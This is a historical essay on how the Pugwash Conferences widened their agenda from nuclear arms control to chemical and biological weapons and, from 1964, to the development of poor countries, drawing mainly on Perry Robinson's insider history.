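# How Pugwash widened its agenda from nuclear arms control to chemical and biological weapons, development and the environment

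## What Pugwash was, and what it was founded to discuss

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are private international meetings at which scientists, and later other scholars and officials, discuss war, weapons and the public effects of science. They began in July 1957 in the Nova Scotia fishing village of Pugwash, to get scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss the hydrogen bomb. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who ran it for its first sixteen years. The Norwegian Nobel Committee cited only their work on nuclear arms, but Pugwash had also been discussing chemical and biological weapons since 1959, the development of poor countries since the mid-1960s, and population, energy and the environment since about 1970. Members disagreed about how much time those subjects deserved, and both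 sides could find support in the founding documents.

### From a manifesto to a meeting

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat in waters that were supposed to be safe. One of the crew died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, treat the fallout scare as crucial background to Pugwash. Rotblat worked out from Japanese measurements that the bomb had produced far more radioactive contamination than the official account allowed, and kept the philosopher Bertrand Russell informed. Russell warned of the danger on BBC radio that December, then drafted a statement for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein signed it in the last days of his life. Russell read it to a packed press conference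 at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955, with Rotblat in the chair, as Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*.

Eleven people signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), nine of them already Nobel laureates. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. A treaty against using the bombs would not remove that danger, they argued, because both sides would start making them as soon as war broke out, and a side that held back would lose. Governments therefore had to give up war itself. The signatories would still welcome an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, but "only as a first step", since it would lower tension and ease the fear of sudden attack. They called on scientists to meet at a conference and assess the dangers.

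Prime Minister Nehru offered to host the meeting in India, and invitations went out for December 1956, but Russell cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organizers then went back to a letter from Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist. Within days of the press conference, he had offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, where he was born. Some of the organizers had taken the letter for a hoax, because Captain Pugwash was a cartoon pirate on British television.

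Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China. Perry Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, an insider's history of Pugwash's work on chemical and biological weapons, counts fifteen physicists, two chemists, two physicians, a biophysicist, a biologist and a lawyer. They divided into three committees, on the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons, and the social responsibility of scientists. Rotblat had thought the meeting more likely than not to break up in disagreement, but twenty of the twenty-two signed a common statement. The participants also appointed a Continuing Committee of five, with Russell as chairman, to arrange more meetings.

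Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. He became friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, campaigned in public for better relations with Moscow, and pressed for changes to the wording of the final statement at the fifth conference, in 1959. American members feared that the public would mistake his views for theirs, and the committee stopped asking him for money. The Americans wanted to drop "Pugwash" from the name or, failing that, to call the body P-COSWA, with a silent P. The conferences kept their full name, which does not mention weapons.

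After Eaton, Pugwash had no single patron. An Austrian foundation covered most of the cost of the third and fourth conferences, and private donors also helped, usually anonymously. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences normally paid for the annual conference.

### How Pugwash works, and who counts as a member

The committee settled the form of the meetings in December 1957, after what Rotblat remembered as its only vote. Russell wanted large gatherings that would address resolutions to the world. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted very small meetings on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. A third option was a mid-sized conference where scientists would clarify their own thinking and study the social implications of scientific progress. A narrow majority chose Szilard's small meetings as the main activity, with occasional mid-sized conferences. The small meetings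 grew into the workshops and symposia, and the mid-sized ones became the annual conference. So from its first winter Pugwash had a format suited to arms control and another that could cover almost any effect of science on society.

The committee chose the participants, often on a personal recommendation, and they came as individuals, speaking for no government or institution. Discussion was closed, apart from some plenary sessions, and no one could report outside the room who had said what. This was meant to encourage candour, since people will try out half-formed ideas in private that they would never risk in front of a reporter. Participants from communist countries were less independent than "as individuals" suggests. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how those states picked scientists they considered reliable, and briefed and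 debriefed them around each conference. Western organizers knew this and found it useful, because a Soviet participant could take an idea directly to the Kremlin.

The national groups, the self-governing Pugwash committees of single countries, sit below the committee. There were ten by 1962 and more than thirty ten years later. Each raises its own money, pays the centre an agreed annual sum and takes its turn as host. From 1964 the committee also sponsored study groups, in which a few specialists meet repeatedly on one subject, but according to Perry Robinson these met only where a national group was willing and able to host them. A new subject therefore needed a national group to sponsor it as well as the committee's approval. The centre stayed tiny, with a secretary-general (Rotblat until 1973) and a small office in London, and later others in Geneva, Rome and Cambridge, Massachusetts.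 The Continuing Committee became the Pugwash Council in 1975. Its members are elected for five years at the quinquennial conferences, larger gatherings where participants review Pugwash's aims. Under the bylaws that Pugwash (2025) adopted, they still represent no country or national group.

The word "member" causes trouble, because in the ordinary sense there are none. Rotblat called Pugwash amorphous, "with no formal membership", and Pugwash uses the same phrase about itself today. Kraft and Sachse avoid the word and speak of "Pugwashites", people who have attended at least one conference. Perry Robinson is looser: anyone who accepts an invitation to any Pugwash meeting becomes a member automatically, and receives the newsletter. His is the usable definition, since it yields a number, about 2,800 living people in the late 1990s. (National groups may have their own rules. British Pugwash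 (2025) does enrol members, and invites anyone in the UK with suitable training or experience to join.)

A total of that sort is a poor measure of Pugwash's health. The international body has no dues or renewals, so in practice the list shrinks only when people die. It grows whenever a meeting brings in newcomers, whatever the subject. New topics also add new specialists, because a conference on germ weapons needs microbiologists and one on poverty needs economists. A longer list shows that Pugwash kept inviting new people, but not whether earlier participants stayed interested. Judging that would require knowing who kept coming back, which depended partly on the committee, since being invited one year did not guarantee an invitation the next.

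### A narrow reading and a broad one

Pugwash's early documents offered good support to anyone who wanted it to keep to nuclear weapons. The hydrogen bomb was the only weapon described in the manifesto, and the attached resolution concerned nuclear weapons and world war. The manifesto does not mention poverty, population or the natural environment. Two of the three committees in 1957 dealt with atomic energy.

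But the signatories had also written of "weapons of mass destruction", and Perry Robinson points out that by 1955 this was a technical term at the United Nations, which had used it since 1947–48 for chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as nuclear ones. The signatories had also called for an end to war itself. The scientists at the first conference repeated this call in their statement (Pugwash, 1957), saying that limits on weapons would not be enough and that war had to be "finally eliminated". They thought the greatest peril was a war between two smaller nations that drew in Russia and America on opposite sides. If they were right, it would be hard to exclude the reasons smaller nations go to war from Pugwash's discussions.

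The broad reading got much firmer support a year later. The third conference opened in Kitzbühel, Austria, in September 1958 and ended in Vienna. There the participants adopted the Vienna Declaration, a statement of principles that the Austrian chemist Engelbert Broda called a credo of the movement. Russell (1959) sent it to many thousands of scientists around the world with a questionnaire, whose first question was whether they agreed that scientists should concern themselves with the social and political implications of scientific progress.

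Four of the declaration's seven sections cover familiar subjects: the need to end wars, the arms race, the effects of a nuclear war, and the hazards of bomb tests. The declaration repeats the manifesto's argument and adds an estimate. Since nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, it estimates that a major industrial power at war would need less than a year to begin accumulating them again. It says that local wars must end too, because any of them might spread.

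The other three sections are about science. In one, the participants described the very low standard of living in "underdeveloped" countries as a lasting source of international tension, and called for studies and programmes to industrialize those countries. They argued that industry would improve the lives of most of the world's people and remove occasions for conflict between the great powers. In the last section, they said that scientists become aware early of both the danger and the promise in new discoveries, and therefore have "a special responsibility in relation to the most pressing problems of our times". Read literally, this responsibility extends to any pressing problem that involves some science.

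The same conference also gave the Continuing Committee more careful, practical advice on what to discuss. It recommended concentrating on easing international tension, mutual security, ending war, nuclear control and disarmament, and the scientist's role in "a peaceful and abundant world". The development of poor countries came after these, as a related subject. The participants left the choice of topics to the committee because it "might well depend upon the state of international relations at the time", which in effect allowed the committee to change its agenda as circumstances changed. They added that the meetings mattered as much as their subjects. On that view, a discussion of crop yields could be worth holding simply because both Russians and Americans took part.

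The texts support a broad agenda, but more clearly for some subjects than for others. Chemical and biological weapons fit the manifesto's wording, and the 1958 text lists development by name, in second place. Neither text mentions environmental damage other than fallout, and the tone in 1958 was at odds with environmental concern. The participants held that the true purpose of science included "man's mastery over the forces of nature". Later members who wanted to add the environment had to base their case on the general sentence about responsibility.

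### Three kinds of added subject

Widening the agenda could thus mean three different things, and an argument that works for one may do nothing for the others.

A conference on chemical and biological warfare, such as the one in 1959, applies Pugwash's original purpose to different weapons. The end product is still a treaty, and much of what Pugwash knew about inspection and East–West bargaining still applies, although different scientists have to take part.

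Some subjects were on Pugwash's agenda as supposed causes of conflict. The case for discussing development, for example, rested on a prediction that less poverty would mean less war. A programme for a conference on developing countries, printed in the Pugwash newsletter, listed population growth, food, water and energy, followed by the burden of armaments on those countries (Pugwash, 1965). A later newsletter report on an argument over priorities still added in brackets that development made a "consequent contribution to world stability" (Pugwash, 1979). If the prediction is wrong, or takes fifty years to come true, development may still be worth discussing, but there is less reason for a body founded to prevent nuclear war to discuss it.

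One argument for widening the agenda was that Pugwash should address environmental damage if it threatened civilization by itself, even without a link to war. The Pugwash Council made this argument in 1988 at Dagomys, on the Soviet Black Sea coast, when it asked scientists to extend their concern to the destruction of the environment and the denial of basic needs to a growing majority of people, without reducing their commitment to arms reduction. The argument is hard to limit because it applies to many global dangers, and Pugwash had no obvious advantage over other bodies in addressing most of them.

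These differ more in the argument being made than in the topic. Poverty, for example, appears in 1958 as a source of tension and in 1988 as a danger in its own right.

### When nuclear war drew attention, and when it did not

Public alarm about nuclear weapons ran high from the Bikini accident of 1954 through the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1961 and 1962. It fell after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere and with them most of the news about fallout. The lull lasted, with interruptions, through the years of détente, the easing of relations between the blocs that brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, even though the Soviet stockpile kept growing throughout. Alarm returned between about 1979 and 1983, when the superpowers' new missiles in Europe set off huge protests, and eased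 again after the treaty of 1987 that abolished missiles of that class. A second, deeper lull began with the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, interrupted briefly by the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. These periods have no exact boundaries. Kraft and Sachse note that some historians date détente in Europe from the early 1960s and others from the end of the decade. They also raise the possibility, without settling it, that the treaties Pugwash had welcomed weakened the organization.

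## Chemical and biological weapons, 1958 to 1997

Chemical and biological warfare (CBW) was the first subject Pugwash added to its agenda. Members have made some of their largest claims about this subject, saying they helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

Most of what follows about the work itself comes from Perry Robinson, a British chemist who joined it in 1968 and was still involved when he wrote its history thirty years later. Several of the people whose influence he was assessing, including Rotblat, commented on his drafts. He called his conclusions tentative, partly because everyone who had attended Pugwash meetings still had to keep them confidential. He is a good source on what the groups did, but his judgment of how much difference they made needs checking.

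### The conference of 1959

At Kitzbühel in September 1958, several speakers warned that chemical and biological weapons were developing quickly. Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, took part, having raised the same concern with Rotblat some months before. Kaplan's former chief, the Canadian doctor Brock Chisholm, also attended. Chisholm had run the WHO during the Korean War, when China and North Korea accused the United Nations forces of germ warfare. He had told his staff to prepare an investigating team, but it never went. The United States wanted the Red Cross to investigate instead, and the Soviet Union vetoed that in the Security Council. No body existed that both sides would trust to investigate such a charge, and according to Perry Robinson, this was what first drew Pugwash to the subject.

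In March 1959 Rotblat (1959) wrote to 29 scientists in ten countries to propose a private meeting on chemical and biological weapons. He wanted them to assess the weapons both as means of mass destruction and as a source of tension, since smaller countries might be able to make them. The geneticist Lederberg (1959) declined, saying he could not fit it into his schedule. Only eight of the 29 scientists were among the 26 people who signed the final statement, *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (1959), which *Nature* printed that October.

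The 26 met in Pugwash from 24 to 29 August, at Eaton's expense. In his message of welcome, Russell drew attention to a campaign by the US Army's Chemical Corps to persuade Congress and the press that gas and germs were effective and humane weapons. That campaign had barely started when CBW came up at Kitzbühel, so it does not explain why Pugwash took an interest. Perry Robinson believes that the Pugwash meeting was the first international conference of the Cold War at which Eastern and Western scientists from the relevant fields discussed CBW.

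At least one Soviet participant shared real information. Mikhail Dubinin, a physical chemist with long experience of Soviet preparations for chemical war, gave an estimate of how little of the newest type of nerve agent would kill a person through the skin. At the time, Western governments kept even the identity of these chemicals secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimate for about another twenty years. Perry Robinson calls Dubinin's disclosure remarkable but does not say whether Moscow had approved it.

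The participants agreed unanimously that any nation, with or without nuclear weapons, might produce chemical or biological ones. Controlling these by inspection looked "incomparably more difficult" to them than controlling atomic weapons, so they did not propose it. They first recommended that all states renounce the use of these weapons, for example by joining the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using them but not owning them. The states that had not yet joined included the United States, Japan and Brazil. Some members had reserved a right to retaliate in kind, and the participants wanted them to give it up. The second recommendation was to end official secrecy in microbiology, toxicology and related research. A scientific committee at the United Nations would help to calm suspicion and be available to investigate accusations.

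The public call for openness risked embarrassing mainly the governments that had less to hide, because Western biology was already much more open than Soviet biology and nobody could have checked whether secret work had really stopped. Openness nevertheless became the idea that Pugwash pressed hardest in this field for the next forty years. Little happened at first, as the participants recommended no further Pugwash work on CBW and nobody submitted a formal paper on it to a Pugwash conference until 1963.

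### Why the biologists got their own group

In August 1962 a working group at the ninth conference, in Cambridge, agreed that the procedures planned for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for chemical and biological ones. In 1959 the specialists had concluded nearly the opposite. Perry Robinson attributes the change to physicists, who dominated the discussion of arms control and approached it in a way that suited a bargain between two superpowers. That approach did not suit biological weapons well, because many countries might make them.

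Ivan Málek of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences and Karel Raska, the Czechoslovak director of the WHO's communicable diseases division, argued this at the next year's conference, in Dubrovnik. They wrote that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones, that a country could hardly protect itself against them, and that what we would now call terrorists might use them. They wanted governments to open talks on biological disarmament and on helping one another against attack. They suggested, among other things, making germ warfare a crime and keeping an international scientific staff to advise on help for victims.

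Meanwhile Kaplan, Málek and four others were on the beach discussing a more practical subject, inspections. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had just visited the arms inspectors of the Western European Union, a defence pact, in Paris. These inspectors visited laboratories in member countries on the continent and looked at production records and the direction of research. The group thought a few countries from the West, the East and neutral Europe might try similar inspections together. If the trial worked, it could support a treaty.

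When Pugwash met at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia in September 1964, 16 of the 74 participants formed an extra group to discuss biological weapons, which were not on the agenda of any of the five working groups. They asked the Continuing Committee to set up a study group that would design a trial inspection scheme for Central Europe and work out how to handle accusations of use, starting with microbes and leaving chemicals for later. The committee created the Biological Warfare Study Group and another on European security, three years before Pugwash decided to hold more small meetings in general.

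Some members also wanted to get away from speech-making. At the 1961 conference in Stowe, Vermont, several prominent American arms-control thinkers, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, refused to endorse the final statement. State Department officials were complaining about propagandists in Pugwash and wanted serious talk between technicians. American and Soviet members had already begun meeting privately. A small closed group on biology would avoid the rhetoric of the big conferences and keep the subject from becoming purely American and Soviet. Perry Robinson calls his link between Stowe and the study groups speculation, but the dates are consistent with it.

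The new group developed working methods that its successors kept. A steering committee, with Kaplan at its centre throughout, chose subjects and people. It connected the Pugwash leaders, who controlled invitations, with the specialists and officials who knew the field. Workshops brought those officials into regular contact with outside scientists. Members also did practical research on questions that governments seemed to be neglecting. Kaplan kept his post at the WHO throughout, and its directors-general let him do the Pugwash work unofficially.

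The members explained their choice of biology in a report that Pugwash (1965) circulated after they met in Trieste. They believed that biological weapons were still good enough only for limited military uses, so there was time to stop their development. With more research, these weapons might rival nuclear ones in killing power, cost far less and spread to many more states. The members proposed a pilot agreement among a few European countries not to develop them. These countries would reassure one another mostly by reducing secrecy in biology and running joint projects in medicine and agriculture.

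The members' favourite joint project was research on detecting microbes quickly in air and water. Doctors could use the results in epidemics, and countries would feel less exposed to attack. If scientists did such work internationally, armies would also have less reason to do it in secret. The members thought it would be harder to create a team to investigate alleged attacks, because the great powers on the Security Council would have to agree to it.

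### Stockholm takes over the work

Pugwash lacked the money and laboratories that research of this kind needed, but Sweden was about to provide both. The Swedish government was planning an international peace research institute to mark 150 years of Swedish peace, and consulted Pugwash, among others, about what the institute should do. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén told the 1965 conference that the government would finance the institute without controlling it. Pugwash summarized his paper in its newsletter.

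The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966. Biological weapons were one of its first three subjects, alongside the arms trade and a yearbook on armaments. Its first director, Robert Neild, was a British Treasury economist who had taken part in Pugwash. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish microbiologist and member of the Study Group, directed the practical work on biology.

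The Study Group had planned the trial inspections in Stockholm in October 1965, after scientists or officials in Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria showed interest. An official from the Western European Union's inspectorate advised the group, notably on the questionnaire that a laboratory should fill in before the inspectors arrived. SIPRI took over the inspections and the detection research, and added a study of a possible ban on testing biological weapons. Inspectors made trial visits in different parts of Europe. Perry Robinson reports that British ministers heard about the experience, but does not say whether the inspectors thought they could have found a hidden programme, which would have mattered most to a negotiator.

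Pugwash soon lost control of the project. The Study Group first suggested handing everything to SIPRI, but it changed its mind and in 1966 asked to keep its direct link with the Continuing Committee because the work had political aims. Once SIPRI had its own staff and money, it did not want an outside group supervising it. The Study Group lapsed after seven meetings, the last in May 1969, because so many of its members were by then working with SIPRI.

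Perry Robinson counts SIPRI's work as part of Pugwash's influence, which is partly fair. Pugwash helped to find staff and board members, and gave the institute a research project it could start at once. But the plan for an institute came from the Swedish government, which had its own aims, and the Swedish parliament paid for it. In February 1967 the government proposed that the disarmament conference in Geneva take up CBW, and the Swedish general staff wanted other countries to reaffirm and extend the Geneva Protocol. Sweden would probably have founded an institute without Pugwash's help.

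Perry Robinson, then a trainee patent lawyer, arrived in 1968, when SIPRI gave him a three-month contract to organize a symposium on chemical warfare. SIPRI had meant to write a popular book on CBW, but the Geneva talks were moving so fast that its staff decided to write a reference work for the negotiators instead. *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* ran to six volumes, published from 1971 to 1975. SIPRI could not wait that long, so it began sending draft chapters to the delegations in late 1968. Rich countries could do this research for themselves, so the writers were told to imagine their reader as a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation.

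### Should a treaty treat germs and gas together?

From the start, Pugwash members disagreed about whether to deal with biological weapons alone. The Study Group had argued in Trieste that poisons and germs formed a "continuous spectrum", so that using any of them would weaken the restraint on using the rest. Its members still kept to biological weapons, because these might one day kill on a far larger scale. In October 1965 they gave the more tactical reason that chemical weapons were too well established for states to agree quickly on worthwhile limits, whereas biological weapons technology was less advanced and a ban was more likely.

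The Vietnam War made this position uncomfortable, because American forces were using herbicides and tear gas there. The Study Group had ignored requests from earlier conferences to take on chemical warfare, but it did so after participants in the annual conference at Ronneby, Sweden, urged it to in September 1967. SIPRI went further and publicly opposed separating chemical and biological weapons in Geneva. Its staff thought that a treaty on biological weapons alone would in effect condone chemical ones. Many people took this position to be anti-Western.

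The British government wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons separately. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told the cabinet on 12 July 1968 that it was hard to make progress on chemical weapons while the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Britain wanted to start with a biological weapons treaty that the Americans could accept, reasoning that once they had signed it, they would find it harder to stay outside the protocol.

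The outcome was much as the British had hoped. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins, the poisons that living things make, in February 1970. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and the United States joined the Geneva Protocol in 1975. SIPRI's side also got some of what it wanted, since the convention covers toxins and Article IX obliges members to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons.

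But the chemical treaty took another twenty years, and by the mid-1970s most governments had lost interest in the subject. Even so, the British were probably right about what they could get. The delay could suggest that SIPRI had been right, and that settling the easier half removed the pressure to settle the other, but only if a joint treaty had been within reach around 1970. Perry Robinson, who shared SIPRI's view, concedes that a chemical ban had no chance while the United States was using such weapons in Vietnam.

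### The chemical group, 1974 to 1992

In August 1973, participants in the annual conference at Aulanko, Finland, proposed a new study group to help the negotiators working on chemical weapons in Geneva. SIPRI, which had turned to other subjects, was willing to publish the group's papers but not to do much of the research. The Finnish national group, under the radiochemist Jorma Miettinen, hosted the first workshop in Helsinki in April 1974. For the first time, a Soviet scientist, the chemist Oleg Reutov, sat on the steering committee.

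The Chemical Warfare Study Group worked mainly on verification. Ordinary factories handle some of the same chemicals that go into weapons, so inspectors would have to confirm that a plant was making nothing forbidden without learning its trade secrets. The group first looked for methods that kept inspectors at a distance, such as auditing company records or placing instruments near a plant. It discussed an accounting scheme that a research institute in Kansas City had developed for the American arms control agency, which wanted European chemical firms' opinions of the scheme. Finnish and Dutch laboratories compared their methods of analysing samples through the group. This work began a well-known series of Finnish handbooks on the subject.

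Between 1977 and 1987 the group also arranged trial inspections at factories in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany, building on contacts that SIPRI had made with companies such as Shell and Bayer. Perry Robinson thinks the preparations were especially useful, because industry leaders had to consider what a treaty would require of their firms. The Geneva negotiators later encouraged governments to run trial inspections, and the Study Group gave them somewhere to compare the results.

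This work produced few results in Geneva in its first ten years. Washington and Moscow announced a joint initiative on chemical weapons in July 1974, but serious multilateral negotiations did not start until 1984. Kaplan, who had left the WHO in 1976 to run Pugwash, wrote in its newsletter in April 1982 that the American decision to produce a new type of chemical munition had made a treaty more remote than ever. He thought Pugwash would have to persevere, since it alone gave experts from opposing sides a place to talk frankly. Other organizations were also working on the problem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (1976) held a conference on chemical arms control in Boston in January 1977 with the Carnegie Endowment, the Ford Foundation and a Harvard programme.

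Members were also arguing about "yellow rain", a supposed chemical or toxin attack on villagers in Laos and nearby countries. Kaplan reported in 1982 that most participants in a Pugwash discussion had found the published evidence far too weak. United Nations investigators reached no conclusion, and Meselson's 1999 editorial, *The challenge of biological and chemical weapons*, called the evidence for toxins illusory. Guthrie (2025), in *The control of biological weapons and the work of the Pugwash Conferences*, lists the refutation among Pugwash's own activities. That gives Pugwash too much credit. It had helped to bring such people together, but Meselson, Perry Robinson and Jeanne Guillemin made the case in *Foreign Policy* in 1987 under their own names.

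When governments became serious about a treaty in the 1980s, most of the workshops moved to Geneva and dealt with problems the negotiators had not resolved. Attendance rose from 30 in February 1983 to 66 in January 1988, and by 1992 members of national negotiating teams outnumbered the regular participants. One late project with SIPRI concerned an industrial chemical that Iraq had been buying to make mustard gas. The researchers traced its normal production and use worldwide so that negotiators could compare rival ways of detecting its diversion to weapons. In his most specific claim, Perry Robinson says that this study had "concrete influence", including on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

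After the treaty was complete, the group changed its name and turned to putting both conventions into practice. Its workshops in the Netherlands dealt with the new inspection agency in The Hague, and those in Geneva with attempts to add verification to the biological treaty. Perry Robinson's attendance figures show how the work grew:

| Body | Years covered | Meetings | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
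| Biological Warfare Study Group | 1964–69 | 7 | 64 | 16 |
| SIPRI's CBW project | 1966–73 | about 6 | about 90 | 19 |
| Chemical Warfare Study Group | 1974–92 | 25 | 312 | 38 |
| Study Group on Implementation of the CBW Conventions | 1993–97 | 8 | 177 | 37 |

Some people appear in more than one row. Perry Robinson counts 645 individuals from 46 countries between August 1959 and March 1998, including those at the 1959 conference and in related projects. Seven countries (the United States, Britain, Germany, Russia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland) supplied more than half of the working time. Most of the work took place away from the annual conferences, none of which emphasized CBW between 1965 and 1984. Pugwash had in effect given the subject to a few hundred specialists, who ran it with some independence. Their relations with the main conferences were not always close or smooth.

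### What Pugwash can claim

The claim about Nixon depends largely on the friendship between Kissinger and Meselson. In May 1967 Kissinger attended a meeting of the Pugwash group on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, where the biological group was also meeting. According to Perry Robinson, Meselson introduced him there to serious thinking about biological arms control. Two years later, as Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger was the main influence on the decision to give up biological weapons.

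Meselson remembered it differently in an interview he gave at 94, published as Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. He mentioned a Pugwash meeting in Europe only to say that he had a car there and drove Kissinger around. They already knew each other from Harvard, where they worked in neighbouring buildings and ate lunch at the same kitchen. From 1966 Meselson also attended Kissinger's monthly seminar on arms control. After Nixon's election, the two ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19* also describes Kissinger as Meselson's former Harvard colleague.

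Meselson's main argument was that a country with a large nuclear arsenal should not want anyone to develop a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. He said it came to him in 1963, when he was a summer consultant to the American arms control agency and an officer showed him round Fort Detrick, the army's biological warfare centre. That was before the talk on the beach at Dubrovnik. His memory was not perfect (he credited Reagan with the anti-missile plans of the 1960s), but he had no obvious reason to understate Pugwash's influence. Without Pugwash he would still have had the argument and the friend in the White House, but the Study Group gave him several years to test his ideas on other specialists.

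The toxin decision is better documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxins, and Kissinger's own paper recommended banning only those made by living organisms, not those made by chemists. Meselson wrote a paper arguing for a complete ban, and the copy he sent to Kissinger survives, heavily marked up by an assistant. Nixon chose the complete ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on Nixon's credibility had mattered to the president. In it, Meselson quoted a *Washington Post* editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism.

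Other pressures pushed in the same direction in 1969. The use of gas and herbicides in Vietnam had angered opponents of the war, and the British treaty proposal forced the US government to work out a position. The United Nations published an expert study of CBW that year. The WHO was preparing another under Kaplan, who wrote to a colleague that it could have "a very great influence towards outlawing biological warfare". Pugwash was partly responsible for both reports, since its members advised on them.

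Members claimed a large role in the Biological Weapons Convention early on. A speaker at the 1976 conference described the ban, in remarks Pugwash printed, as something "we were able to achieve". Perry Robinson was more careful and asked whether the treaty would have come about without the contacts between people such as Kaplan, Meselson and Neild on one side and Kissinger and Mulley on the other. Guthrie repeated the question to an audience in 2025, but he was quoting Perry Robinson, so he adds no new evidence. IPPNW (2023), the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, gives part of the credit for the treaty to non-governmental and grassroots groups in general.

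The contacts certainly existed. Meselson Archive's *1965*, an index of one year's letters, lists correspondence with the US Defense Department and the National Security Council, a letter to the British defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, and a meeting with Lord Chalfont, a British minister. But the argument Mulley made in cabinet, which his colleague Barbara Castle recorded in her diary, was about American policy, and he could have reached it without Pugwash. Perry Robinson says that SIPRI encouraged British ministers in private, yet in public it opposed the separate biological treaty they were proposing. It is hard to give SIPRI much credit for the result.

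The text of the convention is also evidence against claiming that Pugwash had a large influence. Pugwash scientists had spent years on inspection and detection, but by early 1971 the governments were deciding to leave out any serious verification. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted this, apparently for different reasons. The omission had bad consequences: as Meselson noted in his editorial, the Soviet Union carried on an intensive biological weapons programme after ratifying the treaty. Pugwash may have helped to get a ban, but it failed to get the openness that its members had considered essential since 1959.

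Pugwash has a better claim to credit for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Its members worked with the negotiators for years, often in the same room, and the negotiators adopted the practice of trial inspections. Perry Robinson's claims are also fairly modest. He thinks the chemical industry might have joined in without Pugwash, though probably more slowly and with more friction. He also gives Pugwash some credit for making the idea of the treaty respectable. Officials in leading Western countries had often mocked it in the late 1960s.

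It is much harder to argue that Pugwash determined the treaty's timing. The Study Group had been meeting for ten years before serious negotiations began, and it had no power to start them. Iraq's use of mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s, which United Nations investigators confirmed, made the danger plain. In January 1989 a conference of 149 states in Paris reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. The Cold War was also ending. Meselson recalled in the Statecraft interview that the chemical companies' reputation had suffered after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides, and that they liked the idea of being seen to oppose chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee to help with the negotiations.

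The experience with drug companies suggests that early contact with industry was still worthwhile. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the biological treaty, and the American pharmaceutical trade association opposed them. Meselson believed that the association had never asked the companies' chief executives about inspections. When he asked the head of Merck over lunch, the man said Merck would welcome inspectors in its factories, but not in its research laboratories. By then the United States had left the talks. Pugwash had started making contacts in the biotechnology industry before the mid-1980s, but it had never arranged anything with drug makers comparable to its ten years of factory visits with chemical firms.

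## Development enters the programme, 1964 to 1972

Pugwash left chemical and biological weapons to a few specialists who met separately. It took up the problems of poor countries at its annual conferences, where participants had to divide their time between those problems and nuclear weapons.

The American chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the 1955 manifesto, had already argued in *Future Pugwash Programs* (1962) that Pugwash should spend the next five years on disarmament and closely related questions. Because Pugwash had limited resources, he wanted a disarmament conference every six months and no conferences on anything else. The physicist Mark Oliphant had pointed out that even the recent disarmament conferences left too little time for urgent questions. Pauling thought other activities could wait until Pugwash had achieved its original purpose.

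The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed eleven months later, and nuclear war began to draw less attention. In October 1963 Pugwash ran a newsletter item titled "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?" under the heading "How Others See Us". Pugwash held its next conference in India.

### From Udaipur to Addis Ababa

The twelfth conference met at Udaipur from 27 January to 1 February 1964, with 56 participants from 25 countries. In its newsletter, Pugwash named Vikram Sarabhai, the physicist who was starting India's space programme, as the prime mover among the organizers. Development filled more than half of the final statement, although it was not the official theme and Pugwash (1964) published the proceedings as *Current problems of disarmament and world security*. In the statement, the participants named disarmament and the elimination of poverty as the two problems facing mankind.

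One working group dealt with science and technology in developing nations. Its members suggested that each rich country give about 1 per cent of its national product in aid, with a twentieth of that going to science and technology. They said poor countries should raise their own spending on research and graduate education to 2 or 3 per cent of national product. They thought most of the research should be applied, but that about a fifth of the money should go to basic science. To stop scientists emigrating, they favoured guaranteeing a suitable job to anyone who went abroad to train, rather than forbidding people to leave.

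The participants also proposed a small United Nations institute, costing about $500,000 a year, to organize studies of a whole region's problems. Their example was the basin of the Ganges and Brahmaputra, where 140 million people lived and farmers grew crops only during the monsoon. Irrigation would allow a second crop, but if the population kept growing, the countryside would become badly overcrowded, and the money might do more good in industry and transport. Choosing between the two would take engineers, agronomists, economists and sociologists working together. The participants also wanted East and West to share large projects, such as reducing the salt in the soil of the Punjab, so that aid would stop being part of the Cold War.

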